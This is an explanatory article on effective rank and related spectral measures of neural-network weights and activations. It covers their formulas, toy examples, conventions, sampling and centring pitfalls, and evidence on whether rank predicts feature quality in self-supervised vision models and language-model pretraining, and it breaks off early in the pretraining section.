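# Effective rank and other spectral measures of neural networks: what they say about capability, training and goals

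## What are effective rank and the other spectral measures?

Effective rank measures how many independent directions a matrix uses in practice. The idea comes from signal processing, and machine-learning researchers now apply it and a few related measures to the matrices inside neural networks. They call these spectral measures because each one reduces a matrix's spectrum, the list of its singular values or eigenvalues, to a single number.

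A neural network has two sorts of matrix. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes when turning an input into an output, so they change with every input. Spectral measures exist for both. They take little compute and need no labelled data, and anyone who has a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved at one step of training) can calculate them. Researchers use them to compare models, to follow training runs and, more recently, to score a language model's answers. Researchers disagree about how closely these measures relate to what a model can do or what it has learned to pursue, partly because different calculations share the same name and several choices unrelated to learning change the result.

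### From activations to a spectrum

For each input, a layer of width $d$ in a trained network produces $d$ numbers, one per hidden unit. Stacking these numbers for $N$ inputs gives the activation matrix $Z$, with one row per input and one column per unit. In a language model, a row may stand for a whole text or for a single token (a word or word fragment). Each row is a point in $d$-dimensional space, so $Z$ is a cloud of $N$ points, and the spectrum describes the cloud's shape.

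The singular value decomposition factors any matrix $Z$ as $UDV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the space of hidden units. The diagonal of $D$ holds the singular values $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, which measure how far the cloud extends along each direction. If the columns of $Z$ are first centered to have mean zero, the covariance matrix is $\Sigma = Z^\top Z / N$. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_k = \sigma_k^2 / N$ are the variances along the same directions.

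The textbook way to count directions is the ordinary rank, the number of singular values above zero. It is close to useless on real activations, because any noise gives every direction some extent and raises the count to its maximum. Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2023) point out in *RankMe*, a study of image models, that round-off error alone can change the rank drastically. Discarding singular values below a threshold makes the count depend on the threshold, and a direction just above it still counts as much as the largest one.

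In *The Effective Rank*, Roy and Vetterli (2007) give the example of two strongly correlated Gaussian variables. Even without added noise, their covariance matrix has rank two, although the points lie almost on a line.

### Four measures

Roy and Vetterli wanted a version of rank that varies smoothly, so that numerical methods could minimise it. They divide each singular value by the sum of all of them, treat the resulting shares as a probability distribution, and take the exponential of its Shannon entropy:

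$$\mathrm{erank}(A) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

If $k$ singular values are equal and nonzero and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly $k$. In general it can take any value from 1, when only one singular value is nonzero, up to the ordinary rank. Multiplying the matrix by a nonzero constant or transposing it doesn't change the effective rank. Del Giudice (2020), writing for psychologists, describes effective dimensionality in general as the number of perpendicular, equal-variance dimensions that would be equivalent to the data. This is probably the easiest way to interpret effective rank.

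Roy and Vetterli also relate the formula to a 1960 result by L. L. Campbell. They consider $R$ independent random vectors, each with $M$ components, whose variances along their principal directions are the singular values of $A$. Describing the products of their components exactly takes $M^R$ coefficients, but as $R$ grows, roughly $\mathrm{erank}(A)^R$ of them are enough to make the error vanish. The effective rank is therefore the average number of significant dimensions per vector.

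The participation ratio works from covariance eigenvalues and avoids logarithms:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

The participation ratio also runs from 1 to the ordinary rank, and neuroscientists have long used it on brain recordings. It equals the ordinary rank divided by one plus the squared ratio of the eigenvalues' standard deviation to their mean, so more uneven eigenvalues give a lower value. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show why it is robust to noise. If one tiny eigenvalue $\epsilon$ is added to a spectrum of $D$ equal ones, the ordinary rank jumps to $D+1$, while the participation ratio changes by an amount of order $\epsilon$. They also cite a rule of thumb that if the participation ratio is $n$, the largest $n$ eigenvalues usually account for 70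 to 80 per cent of the variance.

Stable rank compares the total with the single largest term:

$$\mathrm{srank} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

*Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) explains that stable rank depends mainly on how much one leading direction dominates, and hardly at all on how a small remainder is divided among the others. Effective rank, by contrast, can be kept high by a long tail of weak directions even when one direction dominates.

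The spectral decay exponent, or alpha-ReQ, describes the slope of the spectrum instead of counting anything. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, find that the covariance eigenvalues of language models fall roughly as a power law,

$$\lambda_k \propto k^{-\alpha},$$

and they report $\alpha$ alongside effective rank. A larger $\alpha$ means a steeper fall and so fewer directions in use, the reverse of the other measures. Its attraction is that it does not grow with the layer's width. Its weakness is that somebody has to decide which part of the spectrum to fit. *Spectral Lens* (2026), for instance, fits separate slopes to the head and the tail.

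### One spectrum, five answers

A toy layer with four hidden units and eight inputs shows how these measures differ. Two inputs set the first unit to $+5.29$ and $-5.29$ and leave the others at zero. The other six inputs form three pairs, and each pair sets a different one of the remaining units to $+2$ and $-2$, with all other units at zero. Each unit has mean zero, and the variances are $2 \times 28 / 8 = 7$ for the first unit and $2 \times 4 / 8 = 1$ for each of the others. No input activates more than one unit, so the covariances between units are zero and the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the variances 7, 1, 1, 1.

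The eigenvalues 7, 1, 1 and 1 have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 of their total. The entropy of those shares is 0.940, and its exponential, the effective rank, is 2.56. Roy and Vetterli's formula uses singular values instead when it is applied to the activation matrix itself. These are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues, 2.65, 1, 1 and 1, so their shares are 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18. The entropy rises to 1.275 and the effective rank to 3.58. The participation ratio of the eigenvalues is $10^2/(49+1+1+1) = 1.92$, and the stable rank is $10/7 = 1.43$. A least-squares line through all four eigenvalues on logarithmic axes also gives a decay exponent of 1.43, by coincidence. A line through only the first two gives 2.81, and a line through the last three gives zero.

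Each step from singular-value effective rank to eigenvalue effective rank, to participation ratio and then to stable rank puts more weight on the largest direction, so on centred data the values can only stay the same or fall. The measures differ by more than scale, as a second spectrum with the same total variance shows.

| Measure | Eigenvalues 7, 1, 1, 1 | Eigenvalues 4.5, 4.5, 0.5, 0.5 | Directions in use |
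|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank from singular values | 3.58 | 3.51 | fewer |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 2.56 | 2.77 | more |
| Participation ratio | 1.92 | 2.44 | more |
| Stable rank | 1.43 | 2.22 | more |
| Decay exponent, fitted to all four | 1.43 | 1.82 | fewer |

If a network's spectrum changed from the first to the second during training, one researcher would report a collapse and another would report an expansion from the same activations.

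### Two calculations called RankMe

Researchers mix these conventions. Garrido and colleagues applied Roy and Vetterli's formula to activations to judge image models without labels, and named the measure RankMe. They normalise the singular values of the activation matrix and add a constant of about $10^{-7}$ to each share to keep the logarithm finite. Li and colleagues cite both earlier papers and keep the name RankMe, but they normalise the eigenvalues of the centred covariance matrix. They also write those eigenvalues as $\sigma$, the usual symbol for singular values, which makes the switch easy to miss. *Spectral Lens* also uses eigenvalues and the name RankMe. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, uses singular values. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) calls the participation ratio "effective rank".

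Both conventions are mathematically valid. Roy and Vetterli defined effective rank for any matrix, including a covariance matrix, whose singular values are its eigenvalues. Their own example with two Gaussian variables uses a covariance matrix. The singular-value convention gives the effective rank of the activations, and the eigenvalue convention gives the effective rank of their covariance matrix, so papers that use either one can cite the 2007 paper as their source. But readers can't directly compare values from papers that use different conventions.

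Wang (2026), in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade*, measured the gap between the two versions of effective rank in Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model with 1,024 hidden dimensions. At the last layer, the singular-value version was 771 and the eigenvalue version was 193.

| Work | Rows of the activation matrix | Spectrum behind "RankMe" | "RankMe" of the toy layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrido and colleagues | 25,600 images | singular values | 3.58 |
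| Billa | 200 examples per task | singular values | 3.58 |
| Wang | about 31,000 tokens | singular values (eigenvalues reported separately) | 3.58 |
| Li and colleagues | 10,000 to 15,000 texts | covariance eigenvalues | 2.56 |
| *Spectral Lens* | a fixed pool of inputs | covariance eigenvalues | 2.56 |

### How many rows are enough?

A matrix with $N$ rows and $d$ columns has at most $\min(N, d)$ nonzero singular values, so no rank measure can exceed the smaller of $N$ and $d$. This cap matters most in Billa's experiments, where he trained small language models with widths from 128 to 1,024 on tasks such as addition and sorting, and computed RankMe for each task on 200 examples. With one row per example, RankMe cannot exceed 128 for the narrowest model or 200 for the widest, although the widest has eight times as many units.

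Billa also tested Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints, on much smaller sets: 51 prompts for factual recall, 26 for logical deduction and 16 for learning from examples in the prompt. RankMe cannot exceed the number of prompts, so it is capped at 26 for logical deduction. It is still fair to follow RankMe on one task through training with the same prompts, but not to compare its levels between tasks, because their caps differ.

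Small samples lower the measured effective rank long before the cap applies. Suppose the true activations vary equally in all directions. A finite sample will by chance vary more in some directions than in others, so its eigenvalues will be unequal even though the true ones are equal. Random-matrix theory gives the exact shape of this spread, called the Marchenko–Pastur law, which *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) uses as a model of activations without structure. With four rows for every column, eigenvalues that should all equal 1 spread between 0.25 and 2.25.

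For the participation ratio Chun and colleagues derive a simple approximation. If an experimenter samples $P$ inputs and $Q$ units from a very large population whose true participation ratio is $\gamma$, then on average

$$\frac{1}{\gamma_{\text{naive}}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\gamma}.$$

The three quantities combine like electrical resistances in parallel, so the smallest dominates. The term in $Q$ is needed because a neuroscientist records only some of the neurons. In an artificial network every unit can be recorded, so that term drops out and what matters is the number of inputs.

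For a layer whose true participation ratio is 200, the formula gives an expected reading of 198 with the 25,600 samples that Garrido and colleagues use, and 196 with the 10,000 that Li and colleagues say their method requires. The expected reading falls to 100 with Billa's 200 examples and to 23 with 26 prompts. Small samples also shrink the differences between layers. A second layer with a true value of 50 would read 40 on 200 examples and 17 on 26 prompts, so the fourfold difference between the two layers would shrink to a factor of 2.5 and then to about 1.4.

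These figures are rough because the approximation assumes rows of similar length and large values of all three quantities, and 26 is not large. The approximation is also for the participation ratio, whereas Billa measures effective rank. There is little reason to expect effective rank to do better. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes that the entropy is more sensitive than the participation ratio to the tail of the spectrum, and a small sample estimates the weak directions there badly.

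The bias comes from counting each input as a pair with itself. The denominator of the participation ratio is in effect an average, over pairs of inputs, of how strongly their activations overlap. The naive calculation includes the self-pairs, where the overlap is complete, and with few inputs these make up a large share of the average. Chun and colleagues leave them out of both the numerator and the denominator. They tested the correction on Llama 3, a language model from Meta with 4,096 hidden dimensions, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. The corrected figure barely depended on how many of the sentences they used. The naive figure was much too low when they kept a tenth of them, although it still followed the same broad rise and fall from layer to layer.

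Li and colleagues give their sample size as about 10,000 in their discussion of limitations, but they list 15,000 texts of up to 512 tokens in the settings for the main pretraining curves. When they recomputed the curves for one model, OLMo-2-1B, with different numbers and lengths of texts, the sequence of falls and rises stayed the same. Garrido and colleagues ran a similar check before settling on 25,600 samples.

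### Centring

Subtracting the column means matters in language models because the cloud of hidden states usually lies far from the origin. Without this step, the spectrum contains one large extra direction that points from the origin to the middle of the cloud and doesn't reflect how inputs differ from one another.

Adding 10 to the second unit of the toy layer for every input doesn't change how the activations differ between inputs, but the uncentred eigenvalues become 101, 7, 1 and 1. The effective rank falls from 2.56 to 1.40 when computed from eigenvalues, and from 3.58 to 2.55 when computed from singular values.

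*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* centres its data for this reason. Li and colleagues also assume centred data, but the original RankMe uses the network's output matrix without centring it.

Wang found that centring can reverse the trend in RankMe. He fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B three times, from different random seeds, with a learning rate fifteen times too high. The uncentred RankMe fell in all three runs, by between 4.7 and 16.4. The centred version rose in two runs, by 14.4 and 10.5, and fell slightly in the third. Three runs of one small model are weak evidence about training in general, but they show that readers need to know whether a paper used centring.

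### Which layer, which tokens

Dimensionality varies considerably with depth, and studies measure it at different points in the network. In Llama 3, Chun and colleagues found that it rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Garrido and colleagues measure image models at the output of the projector, a small extra network used only in training, and use the result to predict the quality of features from before the projector. Li and colleagues measure the last layer because the next-token prediction comes directly from it, and report that their main pattern also appears at intermediate layers.

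With language models, researchers must also choose what a row represents. Li and colleagues use one row per text, the hidden state at the final token, which can draw on all the preceding text. Text length therefore changes what a row summarises, since the final token may follow ten words or five hundred. Wang uses one row per token. *NerVE* (2026), a study of the feed-forward layers in language models, does the same and treats each token as an independent sample.

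That last assumption is generous, because Wang's roughly 31,000 rows come from only 256 texts, and neighbouring tokens in a text share most of their context. With that many rows, the cap of $\min(N, d)$ is no longer a concern, but sampling bias still is. The number of independent observations lies somewhere between 256 and 31,000, and the exact number is unknown.

### A few very large dimensions

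Many language models have a few hidden dimensions with values far larger than all the others. Researchers call these massive activations or rogue dimensions. They occur in healthy models and can completely dominate a spectral measure.

In Wang's measurements of the unmodified Qwen3-0.6B, a single direction at layer 14 of 28 accounted for 99.5 per cent of the total variance. The effective rank computed from covariance eigenvalues was 1.06 out of a possible 1,024, while RankMe in its singular-value form was 120 on the same activations.

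The two versions differ because eigenvalues are the squares of singular values, and squaring makes the largest values more dominant. Once one direction has 99.5 per cent of the variance, the eigenvalue version can't exceed about 1.07, however the rest is distributed. The same direction may account for as little as 31 per cent of the sum of the singular values. A researcher who tracked the eigenvalue version at that layer would see a flat line near 1 and might wrongly conclude that the model had collapsed, because the measure barely registers changes in the other directions.

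One remedy is to rescale every token's activations to the same length before computing the measures. At layer 14, this raised the eigenvalue version from 1.06 to 309. But rescaling discards all information about which tokens had large activations, and it also raised RankMe, which had not been stuck near 1, about sixfold, from 120 to 718. At the last layer, where Wang measured after the model's own final normalisation step, rescaling made almost no difference (192.9 against 192.2).

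This is mostly reassuring for Li and colleagues' results, because their main curves come from the last layer. Their intermediate-layer curves, which use covariance eigenvalues, are more vulnerable. It is unclear whether those curves are affected, because they come from other models and only from final tokens.

### Weights and activations

The same formulas apply to a weight matrix. This avoids most of the sampling problems, because a weight matrix has a fixed size and measuring it requires no texts or tokens.

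In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) study the unembedding matrix, the last weight matrix of a language model, which turns a hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It has $v$ rows and $d$ columns, where $v$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $d$ is the model's width. They compute effective rank from the matrix's singular values and divide by $\min(v, d)$, so that models of different widths share a scale from 0 to 1. Other researchers fit power laws to weight spectra instead.

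A layer's weight spectrum shows how strongly it would amplify each possible direction of input, while its activation spectrum shows which directions the inputs actually excite. A weight matrix with $d$ equal singular values has the highest possible effective rank, but if all the inputs lie along one line, so will the outputs, and the activations will have an effective rank of 1. A matrix with one dominant direction can also produce well-spread activations, provided the inputs are weak along that direction.

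Kulkarni and colleagues trained 108 small language models with different batch sizes, learning rates and other settings. They found little correlation between the effective rank of the unembedding matrix and that of the final-layer activations at the last token. Batch size greatly affected the effective rank of the unembedding matrix but had very little effect on that of the activations. A statement that "the model's effective rank fell" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the matrix.

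### What rotation leaves unchanged

All of these measures depend on the spectrum alone, and the spectrum leaves out a lot. Let $Q$ be any rotation of the space of hidden units, which in matrix terms means $Q^\top Q = I$. Rotating every activation replaces $Z$ with $ZQ$, and

$$(ZQ)^\top (ZQ) = Q^\top (Z^\top Z)\, Q,$$

which has the same eigenvalues as $Z^\top Z$. Roy and Vetterli prove the equivalent statement for effective rank. Since participation ratio, stable rank and the decay exponent come from the same list of numbers, rotation cannot change them either. Centring makes no difference to the argument, because the mean rotates with the points, and neither does rescaling tokens to equal length, because rotation preserves length.

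Rotating the first two units of the toy layer by 45 degrees changes the individual units but none of the measures in the table. Before the rotation, the two units are uncorrelated and have variances of 7 and 1. Afterwards, each has a variance of 4, and the correlation between them has a magnitude of 0.75. The measures keep their values because the layer's eigenvalues are still 7, 1, 1 and 1.

Stretching a unit's output, however, can change the effective rank without changing the function the network computes. Doubling one unit's output and halving the weights that carry it to the next layer leaves the network's behaviour exactly as it was. Doing this to the second unit of the toy layer changes the eigenvalues to 7, 4, 1 and 1, which raises the effective rank from 2.56 to 2.98.

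Layers that represent different things can also have the same spectrum, which matters for whether a spectrum could ever reveal a model's goals. Shuffling the rows of $Z$ doesn't change the spectrum. In the toy layer, the effective rank would be 2.56 no matter which two of the eight inputs drive the first unit to $\pm 5.29$, and no matter what that unit represents.

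## Does higher rank mean better features in self-supervised vision models?

We can't tell from a spectrum what a layer's directions represent, so only experiments can show whether high effective rank goes with good features. Many of the first experiments were in self-supervised vision, where researchers needed a way to judge a model without labels.

### Two views of one image

In self-supervised learning, a network learns from unlabelled data. Many vision methods make two altered copies, or views, of each image, for example by cropping, recolouring or blurring it, and train the network to give both views similar outputs. This is meant to make the network pick up what the views share, such as the animal in the photograph, and ignore the rest. Within the network, an encoder produces features, and a projector turns them into the embeddings that the loss compares. After training, people discard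 the projector and use the encoder's features.

The easiest way to make two views of an image agree is to give every image the same output. Each method therefore has some defence against this complete collapse. SimCLR pushes the embeddings of different images apart. VICReg adds penalties to the loss when an embedding dimension varies too little from image to image or when two dimensions correlate. Even when a defence prevents complete collapse, the embeddings can still vary along only a few directions, a partial failure called dimensional collapse.

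The training loss is a poor guide to feature quality. A low loss means that the views agree, which is only weak evidence that the features are useful for anything else. Changing the weight of a penalty also changes the loss, so losses from runs with different settings aren't comparable. Developers therefore trained a linear probe, a linear classifier on top of the frozen features, for each run and kept the settings with the most accurate probe. Training a probe requires labels, so they can't use this method on an unlabeled dataset.

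Effective rank does respond to collapse. *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) tracked it during training in a collapse experiment with five random seeds. Rank stayed low in runs that only pulled views of the same image together. It started higher in runs that also pushed different images apart, but didn't stabilise. An explicit penalty kept rank up in most configurations but failed in one, where the pull towards collapse was too strong. In *Exploring the Gap Between Collapsed & Whitened Features in Self-Supervised Learning*, He and Ozay (2022) place features on a scale from complete collapse to whitening, where every direction has equal variance. They find that the position on this scale affects how well a model generalises, particularly when labels are scarce.

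### The argument from linear probes

RankMe rests on an argument about what a linear probe can do with few directions. Let $Y$ be a table with one row per image and one column for each of $C$ classes, with a 1 marking the correct class. If the probe's predictions $P$ have rank $R$, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem says that

$$\|Y - P\|_F^2 \;\geq\; \sum_{r=R+1}^{C} \sigma_r^2(Y).$$

A linear probe can't make up for low-rank features, because its predictions can exceed the features in rank by at most one, through the constant term. With 1,000 equally common classes and predictions of rank 100, at least 90 per cent of the sum of squares in $Y$ remains as error. This bound applies to squared error, but accuracy can be much better, because the probe only has to give the correct class the highest score. It could do that for a thousand classes arranged around a circle in two dimensions.

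Garrido and colleagues also cite Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem that a random labelling of points is more likely to be linearly separable if the points occupy more dimensions. For example, four points can take two labels in 16 ways. A single straight cut separates the classes in 8 of these if the points lie on a line, in 14 if they lie in a plane with no three on a line, and in all 16 if they don't share a plane.

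Cover's theorem holds for any extra dimension, even one that contains only noise, because it concerns labels that the classifier has already seen. Linking higher rank to useful features takes three more assumptions, which Garrido and colleagues tested. In their experiments, probes with higher training accuracy also had higher test accuracy. Embedding ranks on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, rose with ranks on other datasets, with correlations above 0.99. Runs with better embeddings also had better encoder features.

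### Choosing settings by rank

Garrido and colleagues trained 110 models using SimCLR, VICReg, two variants of VICReg, and DINO, which groups images into clusters. Every model used a ResNet-50 encoder and trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The researchers tested the features on ImageNet and ten other datasets, including satellite images, scenes, car models, and plant and animal species.

In their selection procedure, a developer varies one setting, such as the learning rate, computes RankMe for each run and keeps the run with the highest value. If several neighbouring settings tie for the highest value, the developer takes the one at the edge of that range.

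In nine such sweeps, the models picked with RankMe were on average 0.4 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet than the models picked with ImageNet labels. The largest gap was 1.4 points. The average gap across all eleven datasets was similar, but the gap was larger on some of them. When the researchers varied VICReg's covariance penalty, for example, the model picked with RankMe identified car models with 51.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 55.7 per cent for the model picked with labels. The researchers also repeated two sweeps with models trained on photographs of species. Selection with RankMe came within 0.1 points of selection with labels for VICReg and within 1.5 points for SimCLR.

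RankMe argues that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. Some of the paper's full-rank models performed badly, and the VICReg network that was best at identifying car models didn't have the highest rank. The paper also warns against using rank to compare different training methods. SimCLR's embeddings had low rank, but its best run reached 68.5 per cent on ImageNet, almost the same as VICReg's 68.6.

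The choice of settings may also have helped. Garrido and colleagues deliberately varied settings that directly affect rank, such as the penalty weights and SimCLR's temperature, which controls how hard SimCLR pushes similar images apart. This is a fair test of whether rank identifies collapsed runs, but it gives much less evidence about runs that differ for other reasons.

### Is there an ideal slope?

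Agrawal, Mondal and colleagues (2022), in *α-ReQ*, proposed the spectral decay exponent $\alpha$ for the same purpose. They argue that the best features have an $\alpha$ close to 1, so more directions are not always better. If $\alpha$ is much larger, a few directions hold nearly all the variance. If it is smaller, theory from neuroscience suggests that the features stop varying smoothly with the input.

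The case for $\alpha = 1$ assumes that the eigenvalues follow a power law and that results about linear regression carry over to neural networks. An earlier paper from the same group, *Investigating Power laws in Deep Representation Learning* (2022), starts from a theorem that linear regression with Gaussian features in infinitely many dimensions generalises near-optimally only when $\alpha$ equals 1.

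Neither assumption has held up well. Garrido and colleagues found that collapsed embeddings don't follow a power law and that accuracy didn't tend to improve as $\alpha$ approached 1. When they varied VICReg's learning rate, selecting by alpha-ReQ gave a model with 59.5 per cent accuracy, although one with 68.6 per cent was available. They also reported a 36-point loss in accuracy when they varied SimCLR's weight decay, but that figure may be a mistake, because the same model came within two points of the label-based choice on every other dataset. Without it, alpha-ReQ's average loss on ImageNet is 2.8 points.

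*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) tested the idea on a much broader collection of models. Among models with $\alpha$ below 1, accuracy fell on three datasets as $\alpha$ rose towards 1, whereas it should have risen if the idea were right. The correlation between $\alpha$ and accuracy was −0.54 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

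### Why noise raises rank

Suppose an encoder has four feature directions with variances 7, 1, 1 and 1, like the toy layer described earlier, and gives every view of an image the same output. Its RankMe, which uses singular values, is 3.58. If we add four units that output fresh random numbers with variance 1 for each view, the covariance eigenvalues over many images become 7 followed by seven 1s, and RankMe rises to 7.39. The added units contain no information about the images, so accuracy on new images can't improve. With few labelled images it will probably fall, because the probe can fit chance patterns in the noise.

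*LiDAR* (Thilak, Huang and colleagues, 2023) argues that real training can have a similar effect. VICReg's penalties push embeddings to spread out, but random embeddings can satisfy them and still be useless for any task, so a high rank may only show that the penalties worked.

Their alternative, LiDAR (Linear Discriminant Analysis Rank), uses the views to separate useful variance from noise. It treats each image as a class and its views as members of that class. $\Sigma_b$ is the covariance of the image averages, and $\Sigma_w$ is the covariance of the views around their own image's average, plus a small constant $\delta$ on the diagonal. LiDAR is the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, of

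$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_b\, \Sigma_w^{-1/2}.$$

This gives weight to directions that differ between images and stay stable between views of the same image. In the example, the four original units don't vary between views, so $\Sigma_w$ divides them all by the same $\delta$ and their eigenvalues keep the ratio 7:1:1:1. The noise units average out to the same value for every image, so their entries in $\Sigma_b$ are zero and LiDAR is 2.56 with or without these units.

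The correction only works for noise that changes between views. If a unit gave each image a random number and used the same number for every view of that image, LiDAR would count the unit in full.

Thilak and colleagues compared the two measures on five methods, including I-JEPA and data2vec, which hide parts of an image and predict the features of the hidden parts. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.21 means that rank and probe accuracy agree on about 60 per cent of pairs, and 0.81 means about 90 per cent.

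| Method | RankMe | RankMe on training views | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, one setting varied at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| I-JEPA, random settings | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |

LiDAR did better in most cases, but computing RankMe on the views used in training instead of clean images closed part of the gap. The VICReg result may understate how well RankMe works. Thilak and colleagues used the same settings as Garrido and colleagues, but for VICReg they measured rank on the encoder's features, whereas the original method uses the projector's output.

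A measure can also correlate strongly with accuracy across a set of models and still select a poor one. In the random search with I-JEPA, both versions of RankMe ordered the models well overall but selected one with 53.4 per cent accuracy, when the best had 69.0 per cent. LiDAR selected one with 61.2 or 66.9 per cent, depending on which of I-JEPA's two encoders supplied the features.

Rank is also a risky guide to when training should stop. In I-JEPA runs, rank rose early and then fell quickly, and accuracy peaked far from the point of maximum rank. LiDAR followed accuracy more closely in these runs. But Thilak and colleagues, who proposed LiDAR, report that it sometimes correlated negatively with accuracy for VICReg's larger embeddings.

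### A wider range of models

Choosing among public models is harder than the problem Garrido and colleagues studied, because the candidates come from different methods and architectures and their projectors are usually unavailable. Arputharaj and colleagues studied this harder case with 260 vision models, 209 trained with labels, 32 without and 19 with a mixture. They measured RankMe on each encoder's output and compared it with classification accuracy on six datasets.

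Across all the models, the rank correlation between RankMe and accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46. It was much stronger within a single architecture family, and statistically significant in 23 of 24 combinations of family and dataset. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.82 for ConvNeXT, 0.90 for RegNet and 0.84 for ResNet.

Much of this may reflect width. A wider layer has room for a higher rank, and wider models tend to be larger and more accurate. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the layer's width, the three CIFAR-100 correlations changed to 0.27, −0.54 and −0.42. Of the 24 combinations, only one stayed significantly positive and eight became significantly negative. Dividing by width can overcorrect, because effective rank grows more slowly than width when the spectrum decays. Still, these results are little evidence that rank adds anything to knowing a model's size.

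Among the 32 self-supervised models, the kind of model with which the idea began, RankMe correlated significantly with accuracy on only two of the six datasets. Stable rank, which Arputharaj and colleagues call NE-Sum, correlated significantly with accuracy on all six, with correlations from 0.37 to 0.89. This suggests that how strongly one direction dominates matters more than the long tail of weaker directions that RankMe also counts, but 32 models from a mixture of methods are a small sample.

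The most reliable measure in the study was intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the cloud, estimated from the distances between neighbouring points. Models with lower intrinsic dimension tended to be more accurate on all six datasets, with correlations from −0.18 to −0.76. This is compatible with the case for high rank. A curved line that winds through a hundred perpendicular directions, for example, has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a high effective rank. Good features may lie on a low-dimensional surface that bends through many directions, which makes the classes easy to separate.

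### Captions, scans and speech

Rank has also given mixed results outside ordinary photographs. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) covers models that learn to match images with captions. Across 30 combinations of image and text encoders, a larger text encoder raised RankMe for both image and text embeddings, and linear-probe accuracy followed a similar pattern. But as the title indicates, a larger text encoder can reduce zero-shot performance, where the model classifies images without a probe by comparing them with written descriptions. The same rise in rank can therefore accompany better or worse performance, depending on how people use the features.

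In *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI*, Ergün, Chandarana and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 58,781 brain scans and tested them on tumour grading and on diagnosing diseases such as Alzheimer's. Adding VICReg-style penalties to a JEPA model kept its effective rank higher through the layers, but the benefit varied with the diagnosis.

*Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) describes an earlier adaptation of RankMe to speech that correlated well with performance. The earlier work didn't report how well the training loss correlated with performance, so it left open whether rank was the better guide. Researchers who work with satellite images also use effective rank to monitor training, as in *Far from the Crowd* (2026), but monitoring it doesn't test whether it predicts accuracy.

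### When features get worse and rank goes up

The studies above compare rank with accuracy on particular tasks, so a mismatch could mean that the task tested the features poorly. Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, avoided this problem by generating images from three known factors, two for shape and one for overall intensity, and measuring at each checkpoint how well a linear readout recovered them from the features. Kakati trained the encoders with a reduced version of LeJEPA, a two-view method that pushes embeddings towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

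In nine of ten runs with the default settings, the encoder learned the factors and then abruptly lost part of what it had learned. The training loss kept falling and RankMe kept rising. In all 13 declining runs that Kakati examined in detail, RankMe was higher at the end than before the decline. Part of the increase came from the feature mean, but rank still rose in 11 of the 13 after centring. At the projector's output, where Garrido and colleagues take their measurements, rank stayed near its maximum throughout.

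Each encoder had lost one combination of the three factors and kept the others readable. Effective rank can easily rise while that happens, because it doesn't depend on which directions carry the factors. When Kakati used RankMe to choose checkpoints, the choice in every declining run came at or after the start of the decline. The median loss in $R^2$, the share of a factor's variation that the readout recovers, was 0.21, no better than from taking the last checkpoint. The same was true of LiDAR's timing in all but one run. Alpha-ReQ tended to select early checkpoints, so its choices were better in the declining runs but worse in the others.

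These were small encoders trained on one type of synthetic image, and the problem depends partly on the training recipe. With the recommended weight on LeJEPA's penalty, three of ten runs declined. None did when the two views had slightly different shapes, and a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image, never declined on the same images. Kakati also notes that the lost factors might still be present in a form his readouts couldn't recover.

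Even so, this result is harder to dismiss than a poor correlation across public models, because Garrido and colleagues restrict RankMe to runs of a single method, and Kakati stayed within that restriction by comparing checkpoints of the same run. A low RankMe is still a good reason to discard a run when other runs of the same method score much higher. Among runs that haven't collapsed, picking the one with the highest rank without checking against any labels is risky.

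## How does dimensionality change while a language model is pretrained?

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Developers track it mainly through the loss, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. In a healthy run, the loss falls almost steadily, but Li and colleagues found that effective rank falls, rises and then falls again, and that different abilities improve at different points in this process.

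### Collapse, expansion and compression

Li and colleagues used public checkpoints from two families of models. They took models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, from OLMo-2, which was made by the research institute AI2. They also used Pythia models, made by the research group EleutherAI, mainly those with 1 to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same texts in the same order. They ran web pages through each checkpoint and computed RankMe and the spectral decay exponent from a matrix of last-layer activations with one row per text.

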